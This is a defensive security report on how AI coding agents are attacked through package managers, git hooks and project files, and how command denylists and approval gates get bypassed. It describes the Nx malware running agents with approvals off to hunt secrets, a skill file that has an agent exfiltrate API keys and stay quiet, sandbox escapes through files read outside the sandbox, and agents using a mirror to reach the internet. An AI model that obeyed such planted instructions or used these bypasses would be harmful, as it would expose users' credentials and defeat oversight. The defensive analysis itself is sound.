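The advice on outbound connections carries over best to coding agents. An agent can do much of its work with access to a few known destinations or none, which makes it more like a back-end server than an office worker. A block on other destinations applies whether the request comes from MSBuild, Python or a program the agent has just compiled.

Linux also has controls that restrict what a program can do once it is running. MITRE's *Execution Prevention* lists SELinux and AppArmor, which let administrators set mandatory rules for programs, and CISA recommends both for enforcing an application's standard behaviour. These rules can stop Python from opening the developer's credentials file without removing Python from the machine.

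## Package managers and code that runs on installation

A routine request for a useful library can lead a package manager to run harmful code, whereas an interpreter runs such code only if somebody has first put the harmful text in front of the agent.

### What happens during an installation

Suppose the agent fixing auth.ts finds that a library is missing and asks npm to install it. npm looks up the name in a registry, a public server that stores packages and all their versions. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that anyone with an email address can publish on npm or on PyPI, the Python registry, and that neither reviews first-time uploads. A project usually accepts a range of versions, so npm picks one, normally the newest that fits. It downloads that version, reads its list of dependencies, and repeats the process for each of them.

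A developer who asks for one package may also receive dozens of others that it depends on. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites an earlier finding that installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Attackers used an indirect dependency when they compromised axios, a popular library for web requests. The malicious axios releases pulled in a second package, which the victims had not asked for and which downloaded malware for macOS, Windows or Linux, as a Datadog Security Labs diagram shows.

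The download came from an install script, which is code that a package runs during installation. Many install scripts are legitimate, because some packages have to compile part of their code for the computer they are installed on. But the script runs with the permissions of whoever started the installation, so it can read that person's files, use the network and start other programs. Until July 2026, npm ran these scripts automatically. Python's installer, pip, can also run a package's code while installing it.

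Permission to install packages is also permission to run strangers' code. An approval prompt tends to obscure this because it shows one package name, not the list of people whose code is about to run. Even if a package has no install script, its code can run later, when the agent runs the tests and the project loads the library.

### The Nx compromise

Nx is a widely used build system for JavaScript projects. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of it and several related packages. The first release came at 6:32 p.m. Eastern time, according to Nx's advisory, which appears in full in OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database. npm removed the malicious versions of the main packages at 10:44 p.m., a little over four hours later, but two minor packages stayed up until 6:20 the next morning. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, an analysis for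 the security company StepSecurity, gives a window of five hours and 20 minutes, apparently because he counts until an Nx owner revoked the compromised account's access.

In *S1ngularity*, Nx's post-mortem, Strumpflohner traces the attack to an injection flaw in the project's automated GitHub jobs. The flaw let an outsider run code with the repository's permissions and steal the token used to publish to npm. The team had removed the flawed job from the main branch four days before the malicious release, but older branches still contained it. Nx has since stopped using stored tokens to publish, and a person must now approve each release with a second factor.

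The malicious versions had an install script that collected GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys (which log a user in to other machines), environment variables and cryptocurrency wallets. It posted them to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. It also changed the terminal's startup files so that each new window would try to shut down the computer. If the script detected Windows, it exited without doing any of this.

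Some victims had never used Nx in a project. Nx Console, an extension for the VS Code editor, installed the newest version of Nx to check its version number, so just opening the editor that evening could make someone a victim. The advisory also lists AI agents among the less obvious ways a package can get installed.

Estimates of the losses count repositories, files or credentials rather than victims. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* reports over 1,400 public repositories and over 20,000 files, while The Hacker News (2025) reports 2,349 leaked credentials. The harm continued after npm removed the packages. Two days later, attackers were using the stolen credentials to make companies' private repositories public, and Kurmi found thousands of repositories on GitHub that matched the pattern.

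The script also looked for the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with approval checks off and prompted it to list files likely to hold secrets. Kurmi calls this the first known case of malware using developers' AI assistants in this way. Some agents refused, and Strumpflohner writes only that the script "attempted" to use them.

An agent's refusal gave limited protection because the script itself took the GitHub and npm tokens with ordinary code. The agents had no access that the script lacked, but they gave the attacker a flexible way to search an unfamiliar machine. The user's approval settings didn't prevent this, because the malware started the agent and chose the settings. An organisation that doesn't need to run agents without approvals should disable that mode centrally, if the harness allows it.

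### Later attacks that reached coding agents

The next big attacks on npm used a worm called Shai-Hulud, which steals a developer's publishing credentials and uses them to add itself to the packages the developer maintains. Snyk, a security company, dates the first wave to September 2025 and a second, which reached more than 600 packages, to November. In April 2026, the same kind of malware appeared in a package posing as the command-line version of the password manager Bitwarden. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, found that the malware took credentials from cloud services, build systems and developers' workstations.

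On 4 August 2026, a worm infected keyv and two related packages. Raj, in *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads*, reports that the three together have more than 500 million downloads a week and that the same malware spread to hundreds of other packages. It also used coding agents, though differently from the Nx malware. According to WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026), the worm added settings files for Claude Code and VS Code to every branch it could reach, so that opening the project would run the malware again.

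In October, attackers compromised an npm package from Tensorlake, a company whose products include sandboxes. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that the malware stole configuration files belonging to Claude, Cursor, Kiro, Windsurf and Zed, along with the usual tokens and keys. StepSecurity again found that the malware planted settings files in repositories. The malware also kept checking whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If the victim revoked the token, the malware would run more code, probably to destroy data, so responders have to deal with the infected machine first.

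The Tensorlake case also weakens provenance as a defence. Provenance is a signed record of where and how a package was built. It had looked promising after Nx, whose team could identify the malicious versions because they lacked it. npm installed those versions anyway, since it doesn't require provenance. According to the security company Socket, the Tensorlake worm creates provenance for the packages it republishes. StepSecurity found that Tensorlake's own release process had published the malicious version, after someone added the malicious files under a maintainer's name. Provenance can establish which repository a package came from, but it gives little protection if the attacker controls that repository.

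The agent is itself installed software. On 29 October, the extension marketplace of the code editor Cursor offered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours (*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, 2026). Arghire (2026) reports in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* that the extension gathered information about the machine and tried to open a tunnel for remote access. An Anthropic employee said the company's official channels were unaffected. Users could not rely on any rule in the harness to stop the attack, because the attacker's code arrived as part of the agent's own installation. Updates to the agent need the same precautions as updates to any other package.

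### How an agent comes to choose the wrong package

In most of these cases, the victim installed a genuine package that someone had tampered with. An attacker can also publish a separate package and wait for an agent to choose it by mistake. Language models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist. Usually the installation just fails, because the registry has nothing under that name, and the agent can correct itself. But if an attacker has already registered the name, a practice called slopsquatting, the agent may install the attacker's package.

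Churilov measured how often this could happen with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered about 40,000 programming questions, and Churilov checked every package name against the live registries in November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. In the study that Churilov replicated, commercial models from 2024 averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%. Commercial models have barely improved since then, but open models have improved a great deal. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported higher rates, partly because they counted some correct code as invented.

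The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registers one of them could reach customers of several AI companies. But registration seems to be uncommon. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered within about six months. Churilov confirmed malware in one of those 25 but did not inspect most of the others. If the models invented every name equally often, roughly one package mention in 2,000 would have led to a newly registered name. Attackers would presumably prefer the names that models invent most often, so the real figure could be higher. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

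Churilov had disclosed the list of shared names to PyPI and Socket, then accidentally published it the next day. Churilov could therefore test whether publication attracts squatters and found no effect, but the groups were so small that only a large effect would have shown up.

These rates come from models answering from memory, but a coding agent can look a package up before installing it. TrendAI found that agents with reasoning and web search invented about half as many names across 100 tasks. However, checking that a package exists won't catch every invented name. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names that small local models made up already existed on PyPI, as low-quality squats or look-alikes.

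A more serious problem may be that agents trust a project's setup instructions. Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of harness and model on Python projects whose documentation or configuration led to a bad package. The agents caught obvious misspellings of package names almost every time. Plausible alternative spellings fooled some combinations much more often than others, and most combinations accepted an untrusted package source. Claude Opus 4.8 caught one such source in all 10 runs under Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 under GitHub's Copilot CLI. Copilot did better in a different test, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6. A team therefore can't infer much about how a model will behave in one harness from its results in another.

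In 270 runs, none of the nine combinations refused a version with a publicly known vulnerability, although the models could describe the same flaws when asked. An explicit instruction to check versions raised Sonnet's refusals of one such package from 2 of 10 runs to all 10. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, looked at 117,062 dependency changes in real projects and found that agents chose known-vulnerable versions 2.46% of the time. Bagmar and Saraf report a rate of 1.64% for humans in the same data.

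Bagmar and Saraf propose a check outside the model that verifies a package's name, source and version before installation starts. According to *YUL* (2026), the check stopped 10 of their 11 attack scenarios. *YUL* notes that it examines only the install command, although agents often write a version straight into a project file. *YUL* therefore checks the file as the agent writes it.

### Turning off install scripts

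npm changed its default in version 12, released in July. As GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains, npm no longer runs a dependency's install scripts unless the project has approved them. GitHub, which owns npm, also turned off dependencies that come from git repositories or arbitrary web addresses. Part of the reason, given in GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), is that a git dependency could run code even where someone had disabled scripts. pnpm, a popular alternative to npm, stopped running dependencies' scripts by default in January 2025, according to Stephane Robert's blog.

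This default would have stopped the Nx script, and it is probably the easiest control to adopt. It depends on the version of npm in the agent's environment, so a container image built last year may still run every script. The approvals are stored in package.json, which coding agents often edit. A person should review changes to that list, because otherwise the agent can approve a script just to get rid of an error.

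Disabling install scripts does not stop code that runs when the project uses the package. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package that imitated an ordinary indexing library and had no install script. Its malware started when a program called one of the library's normal functions. A coding agent could trigger such malware in its next test run, seconds after an installation that showed nothing unusual. OpenSourceMalware describes another group of npm packages whose code runs as soon as a program imports them.

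The security company Checkmarx, which analysed indexed-btree, sees the package as a response to npm's new default. The timing is consistent with this, since the package appeared nine days after GitHub announced the change. But attackers already had reasons to avoid install scripts, and one package is weak evidence of a general shift.

### Pinning versions

A lockfile records the exact version and checksum of every package in a project, including indirect dependencies. When the agent installs from the lockfile, it gets the same files as last time or an error. A project that had locked an older version of Nx would not have installed the malicious one during those four hours unless somebody asked for an update.

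The checksum shows that the file hasn't changed, but it can't show that the file was safe to begin with. Bagmar and Saraf likewise point out that nothing in the process compares names, sources and versions with what the developer intended. If the agent adds a look-alike package, the lockfile will preserve the mistake. A lockfile also covers only installations that use it, so it wouldn't have helped the users of Nx Console, which fetched the newest version on its own.

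Pinned versions also go out of date and keep their known flaws. npm prints a warning about these flaws only after installation. In a test with 20 vulnerable npm packages, Opus 4.8 passed the warning on to the user every time and GPT-5.5 did so once. So the team should run its own vulnerability check rather than rely on the agent to report problems.

The practical compromise is to let the agent install freely from the existing lockfile and require a person's approval for any change to it. Most test-fixing work needs no new dependency, so this shouldn't interrupt people often.

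### Waiting before using a new release

A waiting period excludes versions published in the last few hours or days, so that someone else can discover any malware first. According to Robert's blog, pnpm has enforced a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026. npm has offered a delay since February but leaves it off by default. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, has waited three days by default since July, except for security updates, which may be urgent. This delay applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes, so an agent that runs npm directly needs the delay turned on in npm's settings.

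Kurmi argues that most such attacks are discovered within 24 hours. StepSecurity sells a waiting-period check, so it has an interest in the claim, but the Nx case supports it. Even the two packages that npm missed at first were removed in under 12 hours, so a 24-hour delay would have excluded every malicious version.

A waiting period works much less well against packages that were malicious from the start and that nobody is watching. indexed-btree appeared on 18 June, and The Hacker News reported on it only in late September, after millions of downloads. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had been publishing since August 2023. Development teams would not tolerate a waiting period long enough to protect against such packages. The delay protects mainly against the hijacking of a popular package,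 which is also the case where the agent has done nothing wrong.

### Using an internal mirror

A mirror is a company's own copy of a public registry. If it holds only approved packages and the agent can't reach any other source, installation fails when the agent invents a package name or tries to use one of the untrusted registries that Bagmar and Saraf's agents readily accepted. This is the most direct defense against the agent's wrong choices, but someone has to handle requests for new packages.

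Many mirrors instead copy any package that someone requests, and these offer much less protection. They can even prolong an attack, since a mirror can go on supplying a malicious version after npm has removed it. In its advisory, Nx therefore told companies to delete the malicious versions from their mirrors immediately.

A mirror is also a service the agent can contact, and often the only one that connects to outside networks. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents used this kind of service to pass messages and to reach the internet. Operators should therefore update the mirror promptly and give the agent a credential that permits only downloads.

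### Installing where there is nothing to steal

The remaining option is to assume that a malicious package will eventually get through and to install dependencies in a separate environment, such as a container with no personal files, publishing tokens or cloud credentials. The Nx script would still have run there, but it would have found almost nothing worth posting and no GitHub token for creating the public repository. Strumpflohner similarly advises developers to keep fewer secrets in plain files on their own machines.

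The separation has to continue after installation. If a team installs packages in a clean container and then copies them to a developer's laptop, malware like indexed-btree will run later on the laptop, where it can reach the developer's credentials. The agent should therefore run the tests in an equally bare environment, preferably without network access.

Some projects can't do this completely. A test may need a database password, or the packages may come from a private registry that requires a login. The team can then issue a credential that works only for that purpose and expires soon. A malicious package could still steal it, or alter the project's source code, which the agent's environment has to contain. Losing a test password is much less serious than losing a developer's GitHub token, but altered source code can reach the developer's machine along with the agent's legitimate fix.

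## Git hooks and other project files that run code

A project's build files, editor settings and instructions for coding agents can harm the developer's machine, just as its source code can. Some of these files take effect as soon as the developer opens the folder. Git doesn't copy hooks when it clones a repository, but it does copy most other tools' project files.

### What git runs, and when

A git hook is a script that git runs when a particular event occurs. Git's handbook describes hooks that run on the developer's machine, for example before a commit, after a merge or before a push, and hooks that run on the server when the shared repository receives changes. Teams use hooks to check code style or run tests. If a pre-commit check fails, git cancels the commit.

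Suppose the agent has fixed auth.ts and asks to commit the change. The command gate receives an ordinary git command, but git may then run a hook, which can be written in any language and can start other programs. Permission to commit therefore also lets git run whatever hooks the repository has at that moment.

Git normally looks for hooks in a folder inside .git, the directory that holds a project's history and settings. According to Git's reference page, Git ignores any file there that isn't marked as executable. A new repository usually comes with sample hooks, which stay inactive until someone renames them. Git may also copy hooks from a template folder when it creates a repository, so whoever builds a container image for an agent should check that folder.

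### What a clone leaves behind

Cloning copies a repository's files and history but not its hooks or configuration. According to Git's manual, it is therefore generally safe to clone untrusted content and look through its history. Running git in a project whose .git directory itself came from an untrusted source is unsafe, because hooks and some configuration settings can run shell commands.

This matters when a project arrives as a zip file, which can include a complete .git directory. By default, git refuses to work in a repository that belongs to another user and, according to Git's notes on the check, won't even read its configuration. But files that a developer unpacks from an archive belong to the developer, so they pass the check. The manual recommends cloning the unpacked repository and working in the clean copy. This still carries some risk because the part of git that serves a clone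 has a large attack surface. The manual's safest option is to serve the clone from an account with few privileges.

A clone can also contain a second repository among its ordinary files, and that repository can have its own hooks. Git's safe.bareRepository setting has a stricter option that protects against this, and Git reads the setting only from places that a repository can't change. In April 2026, a patch on the Git mailing list proposed making the stricter option the default in Git 3.0. Organisations that don't use repositories embedded this way can turn the option on now wherever an agent runs.

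### Hooks outside the hooks folder

Defenders could once expect to find all of a repository's hooks in one folder, though a setting could change which folder git used. GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026) explains that developers can now also define hooks in git's configuration, for one repository, one user or the whole machine. Several hooks can run for the same event, and a script in the hooks folder runs last.

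An empty hooks folder is therefore no longer good evidence that a repository has no hooks. The documentation for the same release (Git, 2026) describes a command that lists the hooks for a given event and can show which configuration level each came from. A defender should check this list for every event the agent's work can trigger.

The change also helps defenders, because an administrator can now install a hook that scans for leaked passwords in every repository on a machine. But a repository's own configuration can switch that hook off, which GitHub presents as a convenience. Git's handbook recommends server-side hooks for enforcing a policy. That advice applies even more strongly to agents, because an agent may be able to change the configuration on its own machine but not on the server.

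### Sorting the files that a clone does bring

As a precaution, Git does not copy a repository's hooks or Git configuration when someone clones it, but it does copy every file the project tracks. *Beyond source code*, a Google Cloud article (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026), sorts the files that can influence an agent or its tools into four groups: what executes, what instructs, what connects and what extends. The table uses these groups to start an inventory of a repository's files.

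| Group | What to look for | When it takes effect | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executes | Build files, setup scripts, editor tasks, debugger settings, container definitions, git hooks | During a build, test or commit, and sometimes when an editor opens the folder | Which programs it starts, and whether anyone has to ask for them |
| Instructs | Standing instructions such as CLAUDE.md, and skill files (reusable instructions for one kind of task) | When the agent starts or begins a matching task | Requests that involve credentials, outside addresses or secrecy |
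| Connects | Agent settings, permission rules, lists of outside tools | Usually when the agent starts | Every address and program, and any rule that relaxes approvals |
| Extends | Editor extensions and agent plugins, including those the project recommends | After installation, whenever the editor or agent runs | Publisher, version, and whether the project needs it |

VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files, has received real examples from each group. In March, someone submitted an editor task file from a folder that looked like a coding challenge. Editors such as VS Code read this kind of file when a user opens the folder. The task in this one was to download code and run it. Security scanners missed the file for several days. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's incident response business, confirmed it was malicious. The downloaded code resembled code used in campaigns, often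 attributed to North Korea, that lure IT workers with fake technical challenges.

The second example was a skill file that directed an agent to send API keys and configuration files to an outside address as "maintenance" and to keep quiet about it. It had been on VirusTotal for nearly two months without any detections. Two unrelated settings files made Claude Code send its requests to a third party's server instead of Anthropic's. That server would then receive the user's prompts and source code. At least one of the files also turned off error reports and cost warnings. The addresses appear to belong to resellers of cheap access, so some users may have installed these settings knowingly, but their employers would probably still object.

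The extension example did little harm. A VS Code testing extension included a known piece of protest software, which writes a file whose name contains a political message. The extension still had no detections more than a week after someone submitted it.

Google sells the AI scanner that flagged these files, and a few chosen examples can't show how common such files are. But the explanation for the missed detections is convincing. A settings file can be valid and contain no exploit, so a scanner that looks for known malicious code has nothing to match. A clean antivirus result is therefore weak evidence that a project is safe to open.

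A defender who has time to check only one group of files in an unfamiliar repository should check those that run code, rather than those that contain instructions for a model. An editor task can run without any model, in an editor that the agent's sandbox doesn't cover. Hostile instructions work only if a model follows them, and a sandbox around the agent's commands then limits much of the damage.

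### Three flaws before the trust prompt

Some files belong to more than one group. For example, Claude Code's project settings can define hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at set points in a session. These hooks are unrelated to git hooks and, unlike git hooks, arrive with a clone.

When a developer starts Claude Code in a new folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let project content take effect before the developer had agreed. In the most direct one, Claude Code read the project's settings during startup, before it showed the prompt, so a hook that an attacker had put in those settings would run automatically. This could affect a developer who cloned a repository just to review a proposed change. In the other two, Claude Code also processed input from the folder too early.

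The flaws all arose because Claude Code read or ran a project's configuration before it had consent. Anthropic fixed each one by making Claude Code wait for consent before doing either. Asking only before running the configuration would not have been enough, because a flaw in the code that reads a file can do harm before anything in the file runs.

Anthropic advises anyone building a similar tool to treat opening a project, loading its configuration, and connections from other programs on the machine like incoming requests from the internet. Teams that buy a harness can ask the supplier which project files the harness reads before the user consents.

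The fix gives the developer a real choice, but one approval may cover a lot. The developer approves the folder as it is today, and a colleague's next update can change its settings. An unattended agent may have nobody to answer the prompt, so someone has to decide in advance which repositories it may open.

### Files that take effect later

A trust prompt also doesn't protect against files that the agent writes. The agent has to write in the project folder to do its work, so its sandbox normally allows this. The developer's editor, git and build tools read the same folder, usually without a sandbox. If an agent under an attacker's influence changes a file that determines what code one of these programs runs, the harmful code may not run until days later, when the developer makes a commit or opens the project. It then runs with the developer's full permissions.

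These outside programs can include parts of the harness. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's own hooks, local tool servers, language servers (which analyse code as someone edits it) and various helper commands run outside it with the user's full access.

In July 2026, researchers reported weaknesses of this general kind in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

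A sandboxed agent can write a git hook that git later runs outside the sandbox, even when every component works as designed. Suppliers can patch known cases by protecting particular files, but the problem can recur wherever an unrestricted program acts on the contents of a file that the agent can change. Defenders can prevent the write, review the file before the outside program reads it, or run that program under the same limits as the agent.

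### Paths the agent should not write

Anthropic's *sandbox environments* gives a sensible minimum list. At the top level of a project, the open-source runtime beneath Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to:

- git's hooks folder
- git's configuration file
- the project's list of outside tools
- the folders that define the agent's own commands and sub-agents
- shell startup files, which run when someone opens a terminal.

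An organisation should add editor tasks, agent settings and permission rules if its harness doesn't already protect them.

Some ordinary git operations, such as linking a new branch to its remote copy, write to git's configuration, so developers can lift the block on that file. It is safer for developers to run these operations outside the agent's session than to leave the file writable throughout the session.

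The protection also depends on the operating system. On macOS, the runtime checks each write, so it covers repositories that appear during the session. On Linux, it builds its list of protected paths once, at launch, and reliably protects only the top level of the project. Teams on Linux should therefore have every repository in place before launch and start a separate session at the top of each one. If the agent has to create repositories as it works, the team can use a disposable environment and keep only the reviewed source files.

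These blocks apply to shell commands. Claude Code's built-in editing tools follow separate permission rules, so an administrator has to protect the same paths in those rules too.

### Changes that need review

No team can bar the agent from every file that runs code, since fixing a test may require changing a build file or the test itself. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend a policy that defines which agent-facing files a repository may contain, ideally with an automated review before anyone merges them. Automated review makes sense given the volume of changes, but a person should look at any change that starts a new program, adds an outside address or relaxes a permission. Showing these changes separately helps, because one new line in a task file is easy to miss in a large fix.

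A review of the proposed change won't show a new hook, because Git doesn't track the contents of .git. It also won't show files that Git is configured to ignore. Write protection is the main defence for these files.

Review can also come too late. When a developer opens the agent's folder in an editor to inspect the work, or runs the tests there, the editor or test runner may run code specified in the changed files before the developer has read them. Reading the change on the code-hosting site avoids this.

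One easy improvement is to have the agent work in a separate clone and push its commits to a branch on the shared server. The developer can then fetch that branch into another copy. By default, Git does not transfer hooks or local configuration, so any that the agent changed stay in its clone, and the developer has to check only the tracked files.

### Before anyone trusts a folder

The developer should clone the project, or make a clean clone if it came as an archive. They should then read the files in the four groups, either on the hosting site or in a plain text viewer, before opening the folder in an editor or starting an agent there. It is also worth listing the active hooks, including any that come from the machine's own configuration. The developer can give an informed answer to the trust prompt only after these checks.

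Few people will do all this for every repository. Even if they do, it may not be enough for a stranger's project, because a malicious build file can look ordinary. It is safer to open an unfamiliar project in a disposable container or virtual machine without credentials, as recommended earlier for installing packages. A coding challenge from an unknown recruiter should be opened this way even if it passes every check.

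A company can approve these files once in its own repositories and recheck them whenever they change. The checks have to cover unmerged branches, since the keyv worm wasn't limited to the main branch.

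## What command lists and approval prompts can enforce

Once a developer has trusted a project, the command gate determines which of the agent's commands need review. Commands on neither the denylist nor the allowlist go to the user or, in newer products, to a second model acting as judge.

### When rules conflict

A command can match more than one rule. If a team allows all git commands but denies uploads through git, an upload matches both rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, even when a later rule is more specific. A team that denies every command of a cloud provider's tool therefore can't use an allow rule to exempt a harmless one, and has to write narrower deny rules instead.

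OpenAI's *Rules* describes a similar gate, still labeled experimental, for Codex. The possible decisions are forbidden, prompt and allow, and Codex applies the most restrictive one that matches. Docker's *Permissions* gives a different order for Docker's agent: deny, then allow, then ask. If a command matches both an allow rule and an ask rule, Claude Code and Codex stop to ask, but Docker's agent runs it. Anyone who copies rules from one product to another should check the order first.

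Rules can also come from several places, including an administrator and the project itself. In Claude Code, a deny rule from any source beats an allow rule from any other, and developers can't override their administrator's rules. Claude Code ignores a project's allow rules until the developer trusts the folder, but applies its deny and ask rules immediately, since those can only restrict the agent.

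The harness enforces all these rules whatever the model decides. An instruction in the conversation is weaker. Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that the judge model will block pushes if a user says "don't push", but that the instruction can disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for "a hard guarantee", but that guarantee covers only commands whose text matches the rule. Anthropic's documentation on rules warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

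### Many commands, one effect

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, define this gap between a rule and its purpose precisely. In slightly simplified form, their definitions are:

- A rule r takes a command c and its arguments a. If r(c, a) is true, the rule blocks the command.
- A denylist L is a set of rules. It blocks a command if any of its rules does.
- An operation o changes the machine from one state, s, to another, s′ = o(s). A command performs o if running it produces that change.
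- L fully blocks o if it blocks every available command that can perform o. It incompletely blocks o if it blocks at least one of those commands and misses at least one.

A rule checks only the text of a command, but the harm is a change in the machine's state, and many commands can produce the same change. Suppose a denylist blocks six common programs that display files, to keep an agent from reading a settings file that contains passwords. If a seventh program can also display the file, the passwords can still end up in the agent's output. This doesn't require a flaw in the seventh program, and displaying the file may be part of its normal function.

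The definition of "incompletely blocks" requires the list to block at least one command that performs the operation. Without that condition, every list would fail, because none is meant to block everything. Chen and Lin didn't interview the people who wrote the lists, so they infer what each list was meant to stop from what it does stop. This inference seems reasonable for a list that names six ways to read the same file, but it is less certain for a list with one entry, whose writer may have been reacting to one bad experience with that command.

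### What 1,709 denylists missed

Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, from projects on GitHub. Of the lists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex. Nearly all came from projects with fewer than 100 stars, so the lists show what ordinary users write, and a company with a security team might write better ones.

The study covered seven operations on files: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the documentation for each command in a standard Debian Linux image and proposed which of these operations the command could perform. The researchers' software then ran the command on marker files in a sandbox and checked whether the expected change had happened. If it hadn't, the model got the error message and up to five attempts to correct its proposal. The software did the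 same for the commands on each denylist, then looked for unlisted commands with the same effects. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, so attackers and defenders could afford to repeat it.

For each of seven operations, Chen and Lin calculated how many of the denylists meant to block it missed at least one command that could perform it. The share ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation. These figures don't measure the share of attacks that would succeed.

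The rates were high for all three agents and for both popular and obscure projects. The lowest rate in any popularity group was 44.4%. For four of the seven operations, the most popular projects had the lowest rates, but only 11 lists came from projects with at least 1,000 stars, too few to conclude much.

The true rates could be higher, because the model may have missed other commands that get around the lists. The gaps that Chen and Lin report are real, since the software ran each command and observed its effect. The study left out network operations, which would have required simulated servers, so it provides no direct evidence about lists meant to stop uploads or downloads. Those lists probably have similar gaps, since most of the tools in an agent's inventory can reach the network.

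A command that the denylist misses goes on to the allowlist, and if nothing matches there, a person or a judge model decides whether it runs. Chen and Lin nevertheless treat the denylist as the most important part of the gate, because they believe users approve nearly everything they see. If users did read the prompts carefully, gaps in the denylist would be much less serious.

### Why the gaps are hard to close

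Chen and Lin tested three explanations for the gaps and confirmed two. One is that the people who write the lists don't know about less common commands. For most operations, the lists were more likely to miss less popular commands, as measured by Debian's statistics on how many people have each package installed.

The other explanation is that authors leave out commands with several uses because the agent needs them for legitimate work. Commands that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. This evidence is weaker, because a command that can do more things also has more chances to be missed by accident. But the explanation is plausible, and these omissions are harder to fix. An author who learns about an obscure command can add it to the list, but adding a useful one will stop the agent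 from doing its job.

Most of the gaps involved commands whose short help pages openly describe the operation in question, so hidden abilities do not explain why those commands were missed.

A denylist would need an average of 217 more commands to block file reading completely, 97 to block writing, and 54 to block deletion. A typical list would need 180 additions to close every gap, and the worst would need 603. The typical figure is presumably lower than 217 because many lists don't try to block reading at all. Even with those additions, a list would be complete only for that Debian image. Installing a package can add new commands, so the list would have to keep growing, as Microsoft's block list does.

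Removing an unneeded program from the agent's image is usually better than adding it to a denylist, because removal works no matter how the agent writes the command.

### Allow rules that cover almost everything

An allowlist can have the opposite problem, because a single entry may permit nearly any action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It adds that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters that are "essentially equivalent in practice". It doesn't specify whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. Either way, many developers had let the agent run any Python or Node.js code without approval.

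Claude Code's auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, partly corrects for this. The harness applies the user's rules first, then approves most read-only actions and edits inside the project, and sends nearly everything else to a judge model. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules that cover the whole shell, an interpreter with any arguments, or a package manager's command for running scripts, so the judge reviews these commands even though the user has allowlisted them. Claude Code restores the rules when the user leaves auto mode.

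The harness needs another list to decide which allow rules to set aside. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes this list as a best effort based on real use and acknowledges that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Chen and Lin found that it omits a standard program that can also run arbitrary code, and they reported the omission to Anthropic.

Narrow allow rules, such as one for the project's test command, remain in force. This is convenient because every test run would otherwise go to the judge. But any rule that allows the test command, however it is worded, lets the agent run code that it has just written and nobody has reviewed.

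### Where approval and execution diverge

Chen and Lin assume that the gate applies its rules perfectly. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tests that assumption on eight coding agents. In all eight, the gate interprets the command's text to decide whether to allow it, then passes the text to a shell, which interprets it again. Li ran each test command through the supplier's unmodified gate and, separately, through a real shell in an isolated container, and looked for cases where the gate approved a command whose effect the policy prohibited.

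The study found that approval and execution can diverge in three places:

- **Reading the command.** The gate and the shell disagree about which commands the text contains.
- **Running the program.** They agree on the command, but the approved program can do more than the gate assumed.
- **Applying the sandbox.** The command runs under weaker limits than the user configured.

Li reported the newly discovered flaws to the suppliers on 22 November 2026, giving them 90 days, until 20 February 2027, to fix the flaws before full publication. Until then, teams should install harness updates promptly and should not treat the harness's gate as the only barrier.

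Li counted 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass shell approval. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, accounts for 113 of them, and the other 58 concern ten mainstream agents. These totals show that suppliers have repeatedly had to repair their approval checks. They can't be used to rank the products by safety, since a project gets more advisories if more people examine it or if it publishes every fix.

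### Interpreting the command only once

Li's proposed remedy, ShellPlan, replaces the two interpretations with one. It handles a command in four steps:

1. ShellPlan translates the text into a plan that lists each program, its arguments, the order in which the programs run and the files that receive their output. If the text uses shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, it refers the command to a person.
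2. It checks every part of the plan against positive permissions, which state what a program may do. For 20 common utilities, these specify the acceptable options and the number of arguments. Before any use of git, ShellPlan also checks the repository's configuration for settings that could start another program.
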